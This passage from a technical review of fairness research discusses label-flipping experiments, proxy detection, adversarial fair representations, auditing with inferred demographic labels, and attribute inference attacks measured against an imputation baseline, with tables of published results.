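They changed a set share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training and validation data. In Adult, for example, they relabelled some of the women who earned over $50,000 as earning $50,000 or less. They left the test data unchanged and ran each experiment ten times. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap on the test data.

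| Data and attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap, no labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
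| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In Adult, flipping a fifth of the labels raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. That is close to the maximum of 0.60, because the model correctly classified only 60% of the high-earning men. Random forests and support vector machines gave similar results. In the census employment data, the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over the ten runs.

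The number of flipped labels doesn't explain the difference. Women are 15% of the high earners in Adult, and people who aren't White are about 10% of employed people in the census data, so flipping all their labels changes a similar share of the favourable labels in both datasets.

Across the eight rows, the AUC and the rise in the gap have a rank correlation of about 0.85. But eight is a small sample, two of the rows come from the same file, and the datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies.

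### Why proxies matter

A model without a sex column can learn a prejudice against women only as far as its other columns identify women. Let $y$ be the original label, $y'$ the label after flipping, and $f$ the share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels that the researchers flip. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a qualified person with features $x$ belongs to that group. Then

$$\Pr(y'=1 \mid x) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\,\big(1 - f\,q(x)\big)$$

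A model that fits the flipped data well learns the probability on the left. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 60% chance of a high income given their features, and $f$ is 0.2. If the features reveal sex, the woman's score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, while the man's stays at 0.60. If the features carry no information about sex, $q$ for both of them is women's share of the high earners, 0.15, and both score 0.58, so the model accepts both.

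The results for each group fit this explanation. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped the labels of all high-earning women in Adult, the share of them that the model identified as high earners fell from 53% to 5%. The share for high-earning men hardly changed, from 61% to 60%.

COMPAS has much weaker proxies for race, and its favourable label means that a defendant did not reoffend within two years. After all of these labels were flipped for Black defendants, the model correctly classified 7% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of White defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%. Because the proxies were weak, the model misclassified most people in both groups and the gap stayed about the same, but the prejudiced labels still harmed Black defendants.

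Having few women in the training data affected the gap much less than having wrong labels for them. Removing 80% of the women from Adult's training set left the gap at 0.09. Removing all of them raised it to 0.21, the same gap that resulted from flipping a fifth of the high-earning women's labels.

An employer or lender would have trouble detecting the effect of wrong labels, because its test data would normally have the same errors as its training data.

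The flips were random among the qualified members of a group. Real prejudice may be stronger against some members than others, for instance those in certain jobs. A model could learn this pattern from the job column even if that column didn't reveal the group.

### Deleting the strongest proxies

Comparing versions of one dataset avoids many of the differences found between separate datasets. Ceccon and colleagues deleted the strongest proxies one by one, and at each stage they also trained the outcome model with different shares of labels flipped. As the AUC for sex in Adult fell, flipping labels widened the gap less. The same happened with race in the census data, but the change was smaller because the proxies were already weak.

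This is better evidence that proxies cause the effect, but it isn't conclusive. The deleted columns also help predict income, so part of the improvement could come from a less accurate model. A model that identifies few high earners of either sex can't have a large gap between the two rates.

They also deleted only the most correlated column, without flipping any labels. This greatly reduced both the equal opportunity gap and the demographic parity gap for marital status in Adult, but made almost no difference for race in the census data. Measuring the AUC first can therefore help predict whether deleting columns is worth trying.

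### Testing for a single revealing value

AUC averages over everyone in the data. Sharma's test instead flags a column if one group's share of the people with any value or range of values reaches a threshold. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The threshold formula given earlier follows from Bayes' rule. If a range is $B$ times as common among members of a group as among everyone else, being in that range multiplies the odds of membership by $B$. For a base rate of 0.2, the initial odds are 0.25. A factor of 19 raises them to 4.75, so the threshold is 4.75/5.75, or 0.826. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so it would rarely flag a proxy for a small minority.

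Sharma tried the test on 10,000 simulated records, 20% of which belonged to members of the group. In one column, the test showed that 91% of the people in a narrow range near the middle were members, although the column's AUC was only 0.52.

But this AUC came from ranking people by the column's value, and no such ranking can put the middle of the range first. A decision tree could pick out the middle, which contains about 46% of the members and 1% of the others, so its AUC would be around 0.72. An auditor who trains a flexible classifier would then notice this proxy. The AUC would still be near 0.5 for a rare revealing value, as in the earlier examples.

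On Adult, with $B$ set to 19, the test flags the values for sex described earlier and also several countries of birth:

| Group | Threshold | Flagged countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 66.8% | Jamaica, Haiti |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 37.9% | Philippines, China, "South", India, Vietnam, Taiwan, Japan, Hong Kong, Thailand |
| Other | 13.7% | Dominican Republic, Ecuador |
| White | 99.1% | None |
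| American Indian or Eskimo | 15.6% | None |

By Sharma's counts, about 58% of the Asians and Pacific Islanders in the file were born in the flagged countries, compared with less than 4% of the Black people. Country of birth is therefore a strong proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander but almost useless for identifying Black people, a difference that a single score for "race" would hide.

A flag doesn't mean that a guess about an individual would be reliable. The test flags Ecuador for the "Other" group because 27% of the people born there belong to it, compared with 0.8% of the whole file. Guessing "Other" for everyone born there would be wrong 73% of the time.

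### Adjusting a column instead of deleting it

Deleting a flagged column also removes whatever it contributed to the model. Sharma proposes changing its values instead. If $x_p$ is the flagged column and $x_o$ the other columns, a second model $g$ calculates a correction for each person:

$$x_{\text{adj}} = x_p + g(x_o)$$

Training reduces the group's share in the most revealing range and penalises large corrections. Training requires group labels, but the correction can be applied to new people without them.

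Sharma tested this on the 2018 census income data for California. The education column was flagged because people without a high school diploma were disproportionately in the category "some other race alone". Deleting the column lowered the income model's AUC by about 0.010. The table shows three versions of the adjustment that used a neural network.

| Version of the education column | Group's share in the most revealing range | Share of the column's value that remains |
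|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 100% |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 77% |
| Strong adjustment | 14.0% | 51% |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0% |

Adding random noise was much worse. Enough noise to reduce the group's share to 25.6% left only 11% of the column's value.

The example is mild. Sharma set $B$ to 3, which gives a threshold of 28% for this group. With the factor of 19 used on Adult, the threshold would be about 72%, and the test wouldn't have flagged education. The percentages in the last column are also shares of a very small gain in AUC.

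A more serious limitation of the formula is that the income model receives both $x_{\text{adj}}$ and the other columns, from which $g$ calculated the correction. Subtracting $g(x_o)$ from $x_{\text{adj}}$ recovers the original column exactly, so the columns together contain as much information about race as before. A sufficiently flexible model could learn to undo the adjustment, and the largest possible gap in decisions stays the same. The experiments measure the adjusted column and the income model's AUC, but don't show whether the model's decisions became more equal.

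### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute from all the columns together. An *encoder*, usually a neural network, converts each person's features into a new list of numbers called a *representation*. One model then predicts the outcome from the representation, while another, the *adversary*, tries to predict the protected attribute. The encoder learns to make the outcome easy to predict and the adversary's task hard:

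$$\min_{h,\,g}\ \max_{a}\ \Big[ L_y\big(g(h(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\, L_s\big(a(h(x)),\,s\big) \Big]$$

Here $h$ is the encoder, $g$ is the outcome model and $a$ is the adversary. $L_y$ and $L_s$ measure the errors in predicting the outcome and the attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between predicting the outcome accurately and hiding the attribute.

One of the earliest such models, by Edwards and Storkey (2016), was also designed to preserve enough information to reconstruct the original features, according to *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025). Many newer versions use *gradient reversal*. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect its errors (the gradient). A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient as it passes from the adversary to the encoder, so the encoder's weights change in the direction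 that increases the adversary's errors.

When the adversary fails, the encoder may have removed the information or only stored it in a form that this adversary can't use. To find out which, researchers stop training the encoder and fit a new classifier to its output.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) reports this check on Adult for three adversarial methods. Logistic regression recovered sex with 67% to 72% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. Deeper neural networks reached 74.5% to 85.2%. If 85.2% is a balanced accuracy, a decision based on that representation could still have a gap of 70 percentage points between men and women, almost as large as with the original columns.

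Their own method pushes the representations of men and women toward the same distribution without using an adversary. Deep networks recovered sex from these representations with about 57% accuracy, while the income model was still correct for 85% of people. One version of the method comes with a guarantee, but it covers only attempts to recover sex with logistic regression.

They also tested German credit, as did *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025). Both papers use gender as the protected attribute there, so these results depend on the dataset's faulty "sex" label.

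The problem also occurs on other datasets. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that a new logistic regression could still recover much of the information that adversarial training was meant to suppress. Strengthening the adversarial penalty didn't steadily reduce the amount recovered. In *InfoCensor*, Zheng and Li (2022) cite earlier work with similar findings. They propose adding random noise to the representation, which lets them prove a limit on how well any attacker can infer the protected attribute.

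Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. They used gradient reversal to train a model on many artificial tables, treating a random column in each as the protected attribute. The finished model can make predictions for a new table without further training. On census income data from Alabama, a newly trained XGBoost classifier predicted sex, race and age with an average AUC of 0.783 from the original columns, but only 0.542 from the model's representation with the strongest penalty. This is a fairly demanding test because XGBoost can find combinations of features that a logistic regression would miss.

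The strength of the penalty may explain much of the difference. The three adversarial methods for hiding sex on Adult still predicted income with 85% to 86% accuracy, about as well as an ordinary model. Over 120 census tasks, the versions that Kenfack and colleagues trained had gaps 32% to 75% smaller than the best conventional model, but were 2% to 11% less accurate.

In *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019), Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues criticise adversarial methods because their training isn't guaranteed to converge. They instead penalise the strongest correlation between any function of the model's decision and any function of the attribute, which is zero only if the decision and the attribute are independent. This penalty makes the decisions more equal but isn't designed to hide the attribute from someone with access to the data.

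### Proxies that are also good predictors

Many proxies help predict the outcome for legitimate reasons. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but Sharma notes that lenders generally accept them. If creditworthiness itself differs between groups, any combination of columns that predicts it well will probably also reveal something about group membership. Removing all such information would make the model less accurate for everyone.

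Under one definition from the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it is linked to the outcome solely through group membership, so that it predicts nothing within each group. A credit score that predicts default among both Black and White borrowers therefore isn't a proxy for race, however closely the score and race are related.

Sharma objects that this definition could make the same feature a proxy for one outcome but not for another, and that it ignores how much the feature reveals. For example, the value "Husband" in Adult identifies a man almost without error, but it wouldn't count as a proxy for sex because it predicts income even among men. About 45% of married people in the file have high incomes, and if that rate holds for husbands, only about 11% of other men do.

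Sharma suggests choosing $B$ by looking at features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores. This would make the test easier to apply but would also build current lending practice, including any mistakes, into the standard.

Defending a feature because it is a useful predictor also depends on accurate labels. When Ceccon and colleagues changed every high-income label for women in Adult to low income, "Wife" became a perfect predictor of low income in the training data. An analyst with only that data could defend the column as highly predictive, although the researchers had created the pattern. They concede that it may be impossible to tell from a dataset alone whether a difference between groups comes from biased records or a real difference in outcomes. They recommend that developers look for several possible outcome measures and use knowledge of the field to choose the one least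 likely to be biased.

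## Experiments that use inferred groups to audit or train models

An organisation that lacks group labels can predict them with a classifier trained on a small dataset that includes them. An auditor can use these *inferred group labels* to measure the gap between groups in an existing model's decisions, and a developer can use them to train a new model that treats the groups equally. If errors in the labels halved every measured gap, the auditor would underestimate the true gap, but the developer might be unaffected, because a model with no measured gap would also have no true gap.

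### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender accepts a share $p$ of men and a share $b$ of women. An auditor has only inferred labels. Let $v_m$ be the precision for men, the share of people labelled men who really are men, and $v_w$ the precision for women. Assume for now that the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions within each true group, so that a man labelled a woman is as likely to get a loan as any other man. The acceptance rates that the auditor sees are then

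$$\text{labelled men: } v_m\,p + (1-v_m)\,b \qquad\qquad \text{labelled women: } (1-v_w)\,p + v_w\,b$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (v_m + v_w - 1)\,(p-b)$$

The random forest that Oneto and colleagues trained on Adult has a precision of 0.94 for men and 0.77 for women, so the measured gap would be 0.71 times the true gap. A true gap of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

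For the equal opportunity gap, the relevant precisions are those among people who truly qualify, who in Adult are the high earners. Only 15% of them are women. If the forest's error rates were the same among high earners as in the whole file, its precision for women would fall to 0.55 and the factor to 0.52. The gap of 0.08 that Ceccon and colleagues found in an ordinary income model would then be measured as 0.04.

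An auditor who knows the factor can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap. Estimating the factor requires a sample of people whose groups are known and who resemble the people in the audit, because precision changes with the base rate.

### When the mistakes follow the decisions

The assumption about mistakes often fails, because the classifier and the lender's model tend to use the same columns. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 20% of the men and 50% of the women work part-time, and the lender accepts all full-time workers and rejects all part-time workers. The true gap in acceptance rates is 30 points. If the classifier labels full-time workers as men and part-time workers as women, the lender accepts all the "men" and none of the "women", so the measured gap is 100 points, while the formula above gives 10.

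The missing 90 points come from a second term. Let $\hat y$ be 1 for an accepted applicant, $s$ be 1 for a man and $\hat s$ be 1 for a person labelled a man. Without any assumption about the mistakes,

$$\text{measured gap} = (v_m + v_w - 1)\,(p-b) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, \hat s \mid s)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

The covariance is positive if, among people of the same sex, those labelled men are accepted more often. If the covariance is large enough, the audit overstates the gap. If it is negative, the audit understates the gap by more than the first formula implies, or reverses its direction.

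Fabris and colleagues discuss a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, which argues that auditing with yes-or-no labels tends to exaggerate disparities. The paper proposes using the classifier's probabilities as weights instead, so someone with a 70% probability of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man.

In the part-time example, men make up 62% of full-time workers and 29% of part-time workers. Weighting by these probabilities gives the true acceptance rates, 80% for men and 50% for women. This works because a lender that uses only ordinary features treats people with the same features alike, whatever their sex. If the probabilities are calibrated and based on every feature the lender uses, the weighted gap in acceptance rates equals the true gap. If they are overconfident, like those from the neural network that Kenfack and colleagues trained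 on Adult, the two gaps can differ.

A more accurate classifier can therefore give a worse audit. The part-time rule labels 65% of people correctly, but its estimate of the gap is off by 70 points. Suppose another classifier is right about only 60% of each sex, but its mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. An audit using it would measure a gap of 6 points instead of the true 30, an error of 24 points, and dividing by the classifier's factor of 0.2 would recover the true gap. According to Fabris and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues found in 2021 that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily more useful for estimating differences in true positive rates.

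### Bounds from group probabilities

Auditors often get group probabilities from a separate source. For race in the US, this may be surnames and addresses, which a lender's model doesn't use directly. The weighted gap is then no longer exact. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues show how to bound the true gap in this case.

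Take two invented neighbourhoods of equal size, where the auditor knows only the share of Black residents and the overall refusal rate:

| | Black residents | Refused, Black applicants | Refused, other applicants | Refused, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 80% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Second neighbourhood | 20% | 40% | 30% | 32% |

The lender refuses 48% of all Black applicants and 32% of the others, a gap of 16 points. Weighting by probability gives refusal rates of 44.8% and 35.2%, a gap of 9.6 points. This estimate is too low because the weighting treats neighbours as equally likely to be refused whatever their race.

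A second estimate fits a straight line through the refusal rates and extends it from a neighbourhood with no Black residents to one with only Black residents. The estimated gap is the line's slope, (48 − 32)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 26.7 points. This is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, although applicants of the same race are also refused more often in the mostly Black neighbourhood. The true gap lies between the two estimates.

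Let $r$ be 1 for a refused applicant, $s$ be 1 for a Black applicant and $q$ be the probability that the applicant is Black. For large samples and calibrated probabilities, Elzayn and colleagues prove that

$$\text{weighted gap} = \text{true gap} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(r, s \mid q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

$$\text{slope} = \text{true gap} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(r, q \mid s)]}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

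If both covariances are positive, the weighted gap is a lower bound and the slope is an upper bound. If both are negative, the slope is the lower bound and the weighted gap is the upper bound. If the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, so the true gap doesn't lie between them. The auditor therefore needs a small sample with true labels to check the signs.

The bounds were tested on voter records from six southern US states that record race. A logistic regression predicted who would vote in 2016, and the audit covered 150,000 people in each state, with race known for 1,500 of them. The bounds contained the true gap between Black and other voters in every test, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou. The earlier bounds usually ran from about −0.5 to 0.5, so they couldn't show which group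 was worse off.

The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the earlier method doesn't require labels that can be linked to the audited decisions. An auditor with 1,500 true labels could also measure the gap on those people alone. If a quarter of them were Black, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The bounds are useful only if they are more informative than this estimate.

### Estimating shares instead of labelling people

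An audit doesn't need to know which applicants are women, only what share of the accepted applicants and of the rejected ones are. The women's acceptance rate follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{woman} \mid \text{accepted})\,\Pr(\text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{woman})}$$

Fabris and colleagues estimate these shares with methods from *quantification*, the field that predicts how common a category is in a group of records. The simplest correction uses the classifier's known error rates. If it labels a share $c$ of the accepted applicants women, finds a share $r$ of the women and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the men, then

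$$c = \pi r + (1-\pi) f \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{c-f}{r-f}$$

where $\pi$ is the true share of women. With a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.13, as for the forest on Adult, a file in which 25% of people have the label "woman" contains only about 16% women.

They train one estimator for accepted applicants and another for rejected ones, since a classifier's error rates may differ between the two groups. Their best method, SLD, estimates the share of women by averaging the applicants' predicted probabilities of being female. It then adjusts each probability to fit that share and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

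The main difficulty they study is that the population changes after the labelled sample is collected. On Adult, without the relationship column, the gap between men and women in the labelled sample was about 0.3. They drew test sets of 500 accepted and 500 rejected people with very different shares of men, so that the true gap ranged from −0.7 to 0.9. The table gives the average error of the estimated gap, including for race in COMPAS and sex in the Taiwanese credit card data.

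| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the shares from the labelled sample | 0.397 | 0.349 | 0.334 |
| Count yes-or-no labels | 0.382 | 0.541 | 0.345 |
| Add up probabilities | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.325 |
| Count labels and correct for error rates | 0.103 | 0.495 | 0.341 |
| Add up probabilities and correct | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| SLD | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.190 |

SLD works well on Adult, where its estimate was within 0.1 of the truth 85% of the time. On COMPAS, its estimate was that close only 39% of the time, and the average error was 17 points, which is too large for most audits. Correcting the label counts hardly helped on COMPAS, probably because the correction divides by $r-f$, which is small when a classifier is weak, and this magnifies any error in the rates.

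The test also suits the corrected methods, which assume that the features of men and of women within the accepted and rejected sets stay the same. Resampling changes only the shares of men and women. If a lender began to attract female applicants with different features, the old error rates would no longer apply.

Fabris and colleagues see a privacy advantage in reporting only shares, and they describe two methods that estimate the gap precisely but classify individuals poorly. SLD still calculates a probability for each person as an intermediate step, so people have to trust the organisation not to keep it.

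### Audits without any linked records

Sometimes no dataset contains both the protected attribute and the lender's features. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that has its customers' savings and occupation, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. Occupation links the two sources, but neither shows how savings and ethnicity are related.

Suppose half of manual workers have low savings and 40% belong to an ethnic minority. These figures are consistent with all of the minority manual workers having low savings, or none of them. If the bank rejects applicants with low savings, it could be rejecting all of the minority manual workers or none.

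With three yes-or-no variables, the combined distribution has eight unknown probabilities. The two sources give six independent equations, which leaves two free numbers. Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values of each and calculate the gap for every valid distribution that results.

In 25,000 simulated audits, the range of possible gaps always included the true one, but it was 0.57 wide on average, which is often too wide to show whether there is a gap. In one test on Adult, however, every possible distribution gave a ratio of favourable outcomes below 0.8, so the model broke the four-fifths rule whichever distribution was correct.

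Assuming that savings and ethnicity are unrelated within each occupation gives a single answer instead of a range. With an assumption of this kind, the estimated ratio was off by 0.047 on Adult and by less than 0.001 on COMPAS. An auditor can't check the assumption from the data, and so can't tell in advance which size of error to expect.

### Training on inferred labels

Kenfack and colleagues tested whether a model trained to treat inferred groups equally also treats the true groups equally. They gave their classifier group labels for 20% of each dataset and had it predict the rest. They then trained logistic regressions with a fairness constraint, using either true or predicted labels, and used the true labels to measure the gaps between groups on test data. The table shows averages over seven runs.

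| Training method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Adult: opportunity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap | COMPAS: opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.851 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.681 | 0.285 | 0.325 |
| True labels | 0.829 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.634 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Inferred labels | 0.829 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.634 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Inferred labels, confident ones only | 0.830 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.676 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
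| Inferred labels, weighted by confidence | 0.846 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.672 | 0.027 | 0.069 |

On Adult, inferred labels worked about as well as true ones. Both reduced the parity gap from 0.171 to under 0.01 with the same loss of accuracy, and the 0.004 difference between them is no larger than the variation between runs. On COMPAS, inferred labels did worse, leaving an opportunity gap of 0.099, compared with 0.039 for true labels. They still removed more than two-thirds of the original gap.

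The "confident ones only" rule drops everyone whose group the classifier is unsure about and trains the outcome model on the rest. To measure confidence, the method runs the network several times with random parts switched off, averages the probabilities and calculates the entropy. The cut-off that worked best on Adult was 0.30, or about 91% sure. On COMPAS it was 0.60, or about 71% sure, so the rule kept some predictions that were not very confident.

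On COMPAS, using the rule preserved much more of the model's accuracy than using all the inferred labels, but it left a larger parity gap. On Adult, the rule made almost no difference. The relationship column makes husbands and wives the easiest people to classify, so the rule probably drops many unmarried people. A lender would want to check how the model performs for them.

Kenfack and colleagues report that their method can outperform training on true labels, and on COMPAS the weighted version is more accurate and has a smaller parity gap. But the inferred labels come from the same columns that the outcome model already has, so they can't add information. The advantage must come from how the training procedure uses the labels, and a better procedure might get the same benefit from true labels.

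They also trained random forests on Adult with no constraint, using only people whose sex the classifier could not determine. In one version, the parity gap was 0.009, compared with 0.08 for a model trained on everyone. They conclude that a model can hardly discriminate between people whose group is uncertain. However, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77, and predicting a low income for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.75 and no gap. The forest may have had a small gap mainly because it identified few high earners of either sex.

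Elzayn and colleagues use their bounds to constrain training. The model minimises its prediction errors while keeping the slope estimate below a chosen limit, and a small labelled sample is used to ensure that the covariances keep the signs that make the slope an upper bound. On Florida voter data with true race for 1% of people, the average gap on the test data met the limit in all 12 settings. Training on the labelled people alone never met it, and of two earlier methods, one met it once and the other never did. The constrained models were noticeably less accurate, though the loss of accuracy was often no greater than with the other methods, which reduced the gap less.

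### Predicted sex as an input

Unlike the models in the experiments above, the method of Oneto and colleagues still uses the inferred label after training. It predicts a person's sex, then applies either a model for men or a model for women. The codes for true and predicted sex are swapped between the paper's text and its tables, and only the tables' coding fits the conclusion that using predictions makes the decisions fairer.

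On that reading, replacing true sex with predicted sex on Adult lowered the average accuracy for the two sexes from 88.1% to 87.4% and the equal opportunity gap from 0.03 to 0.01. A single model for everyone, without sex as an input, had an accuracy of 81.8% and a gap of 0.06. All three models had a fairness constraint.

They attribute the smaller gap to borderline cases. Their classifier predicts sex correctly for 87% of people overall, but for only 75% of those closest to the income model's cut-off. So for these people, the choice between the two models is partly random, which evens out the decisions.

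The gain in accuracy over the single model is harder to explain. Predicted sex is computed from the other columns, so it adds no new information to the income model. Choosing between two simple models allows more flexibility than using one, but the comparison model also looks weak. In one test, an ordinary single model correctly classified 81% of women's incomes, although predicting a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

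### Equal treatment of the wrong groups

A model can treat inferred groups equally and still treat the true groups very differently. Imagine four equally common jobs:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C | Job D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Most likely sex | Man | Man | Woman | Woman |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The lender accepts half of the people labelled men and half of those labelled women, so the measured gap is zero. But it accepts 65% of the actual men and 35% of the actual women. Training could easily produce this pattern. If jobs with more men also pay more, a model that must accept equal shares of both labels will accept the people in the best-paid job within each label.

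In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in models that predict a number, such as a grade, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. They tested the common shortcut of guessing each person's group and then applying that group's correction. On simulated data, the shortcut left the gap between the true groups about as large as it was without any correction. On real data about law students and about crime in US communities, it gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than their own method, which uses group probabilities.

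Their method relies on a score that compares how likely a person is to belong to each group with the groups' base rates. For men and women,

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\Pr(\text{man} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{man})} - \frac{\Pr(\text{woman} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{woman})}$$

For yes-or-no decisions, the parity gap is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over everyone, counting rejected people as zero. $\Delta(x)$ is 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.6 for jobs A, B, C and D. Accepting everyone in jobs A and C gives (1.6 − 0.4)/4, or 0.30, which is the true gap. Accepting everyone in A and D, or in B and C, gives a gap of zero.

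The scores also suggest why training on confident labels can work. Suppose the lender must accept equal shares of people in jobs A and D, where the classifier is 90% sure, but can accept any share in B and C. The gap can't exceed 0.4/4, or 10 points, because people whose sex the classifier is unsure about contribute little to it. On Adult the classifier is sure about most people, which probably helps explain why even plain labels did well there. A dataset with many uncertain cases leaves more room for the failure.

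Zhu and colleagues defend less accurate classifiers in *Weak Proxies Are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2023). There is a good case for them in auditing, because a weak classifier reveals less about each person and an auditor who knows its error rates can correct for them. But the correction divides the measured gap by a factor below 1, which also enlarges the sampling error. In an audit of 10,000 people, with equal numbers labelled men and women, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 2 points. Dividing by 0.71 raises the margin to 3 points, while a weak classifier with a factor of 0.1 raises it to 20.

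A weak classifier is enough for training if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, because closing the gap between the inferred groups then also closes it between the true groups. The four jobs show what can happen when the classifier and the model use the same columns. Calibrated probabilities avoid that problem without requiring a confident guess about anyone, but a developer still needs some true labels to check the calibration.

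## Experiments on privacy: what a model adds to what the features already reveal

Suppose someone uses a company's income model to guess people's sex and is right 85% of the time. On the Adult dataset, this would not show that the model leaks information about sex, because classifiers reach 84% to 88% accuracy from the other columns alone. An attack's accuracy is evidence of a leak only if the attacker would have guessed less accurately without the model.

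An *attribute inference attack* tries to learn a person's protected attribute using a trained model's outputs, explanations or parameters. The *imputation baseline* is the accuracy of predicting the attribute from population data without access to that model. A sensitive-feature classifier performs imputation, which statisticians have long used to fill gaps in surveys.

A weak baseline can make a harmless attack look dangerous. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) imagine an attacker who predicts the sex of construction workers in an anonymised file and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone could do as well by always guessing "man", but the attack would look alarming when compared with a baseline of 50%.

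### Attacks compared with imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared several published attacks with such a baseline on two large datasets. Census19 covers 1.7 million people in the 2019 American Community Survey, and the model under attack predicts whether a person earns over $90,000. Texas-100X has 925,000 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Each model was a neural network trained on 50,000 records.

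The attacker knows everything in a training record except the protected attribute, including the true outcome. The simplest attack queries the model once with "man" and once with "woman", and picks the value that makes the model more confident in the true outcome. A stronger version also uses imputation:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t\ \Pr(t \mid v)\; c(y \mid v, t)$$

Here $v$ is the person's other features, $t$ is a possible value of the attribute, and $c$ is the model's confidence in the true outcome $y$. The table gives each method's accuracy.

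| Method | Sex, Census19 | Race, Census19 | Sex, Texas-100X | Hispanic or not, Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence times imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

An attack that uses only the model's confidence predicts race very poorly because it picks among seven values without accounting for the fact that most people are White. The combined attack beats imputation by 1 to 5 points, but Jayaraman and Evans regard the two as roughly equal.

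Even that small gain may not come from memorization. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each value given both the features and the outcome. The imputer, as defined, doesn't use the outcome, so adding income to its inputs might produce the same gain.

The next task was more realistic. From 10,000 training records, the attacker had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (28% of the Texas records) or Asian (6% of the census records). The number of labelled records the attacker had from the same population also varied. A *black-box* attacker can only query the model, while a *white-box* attacker can also see inside it. In this task, the white-box attacker looked for the ten neurons whose activity was most correlated with the attribute. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

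| Group and method | 5,000 labelled records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic: imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic: black-box with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Hispanic: white-box with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Asian: imputation | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Asian: black-box with imputation | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Asian: white-box with imputation | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

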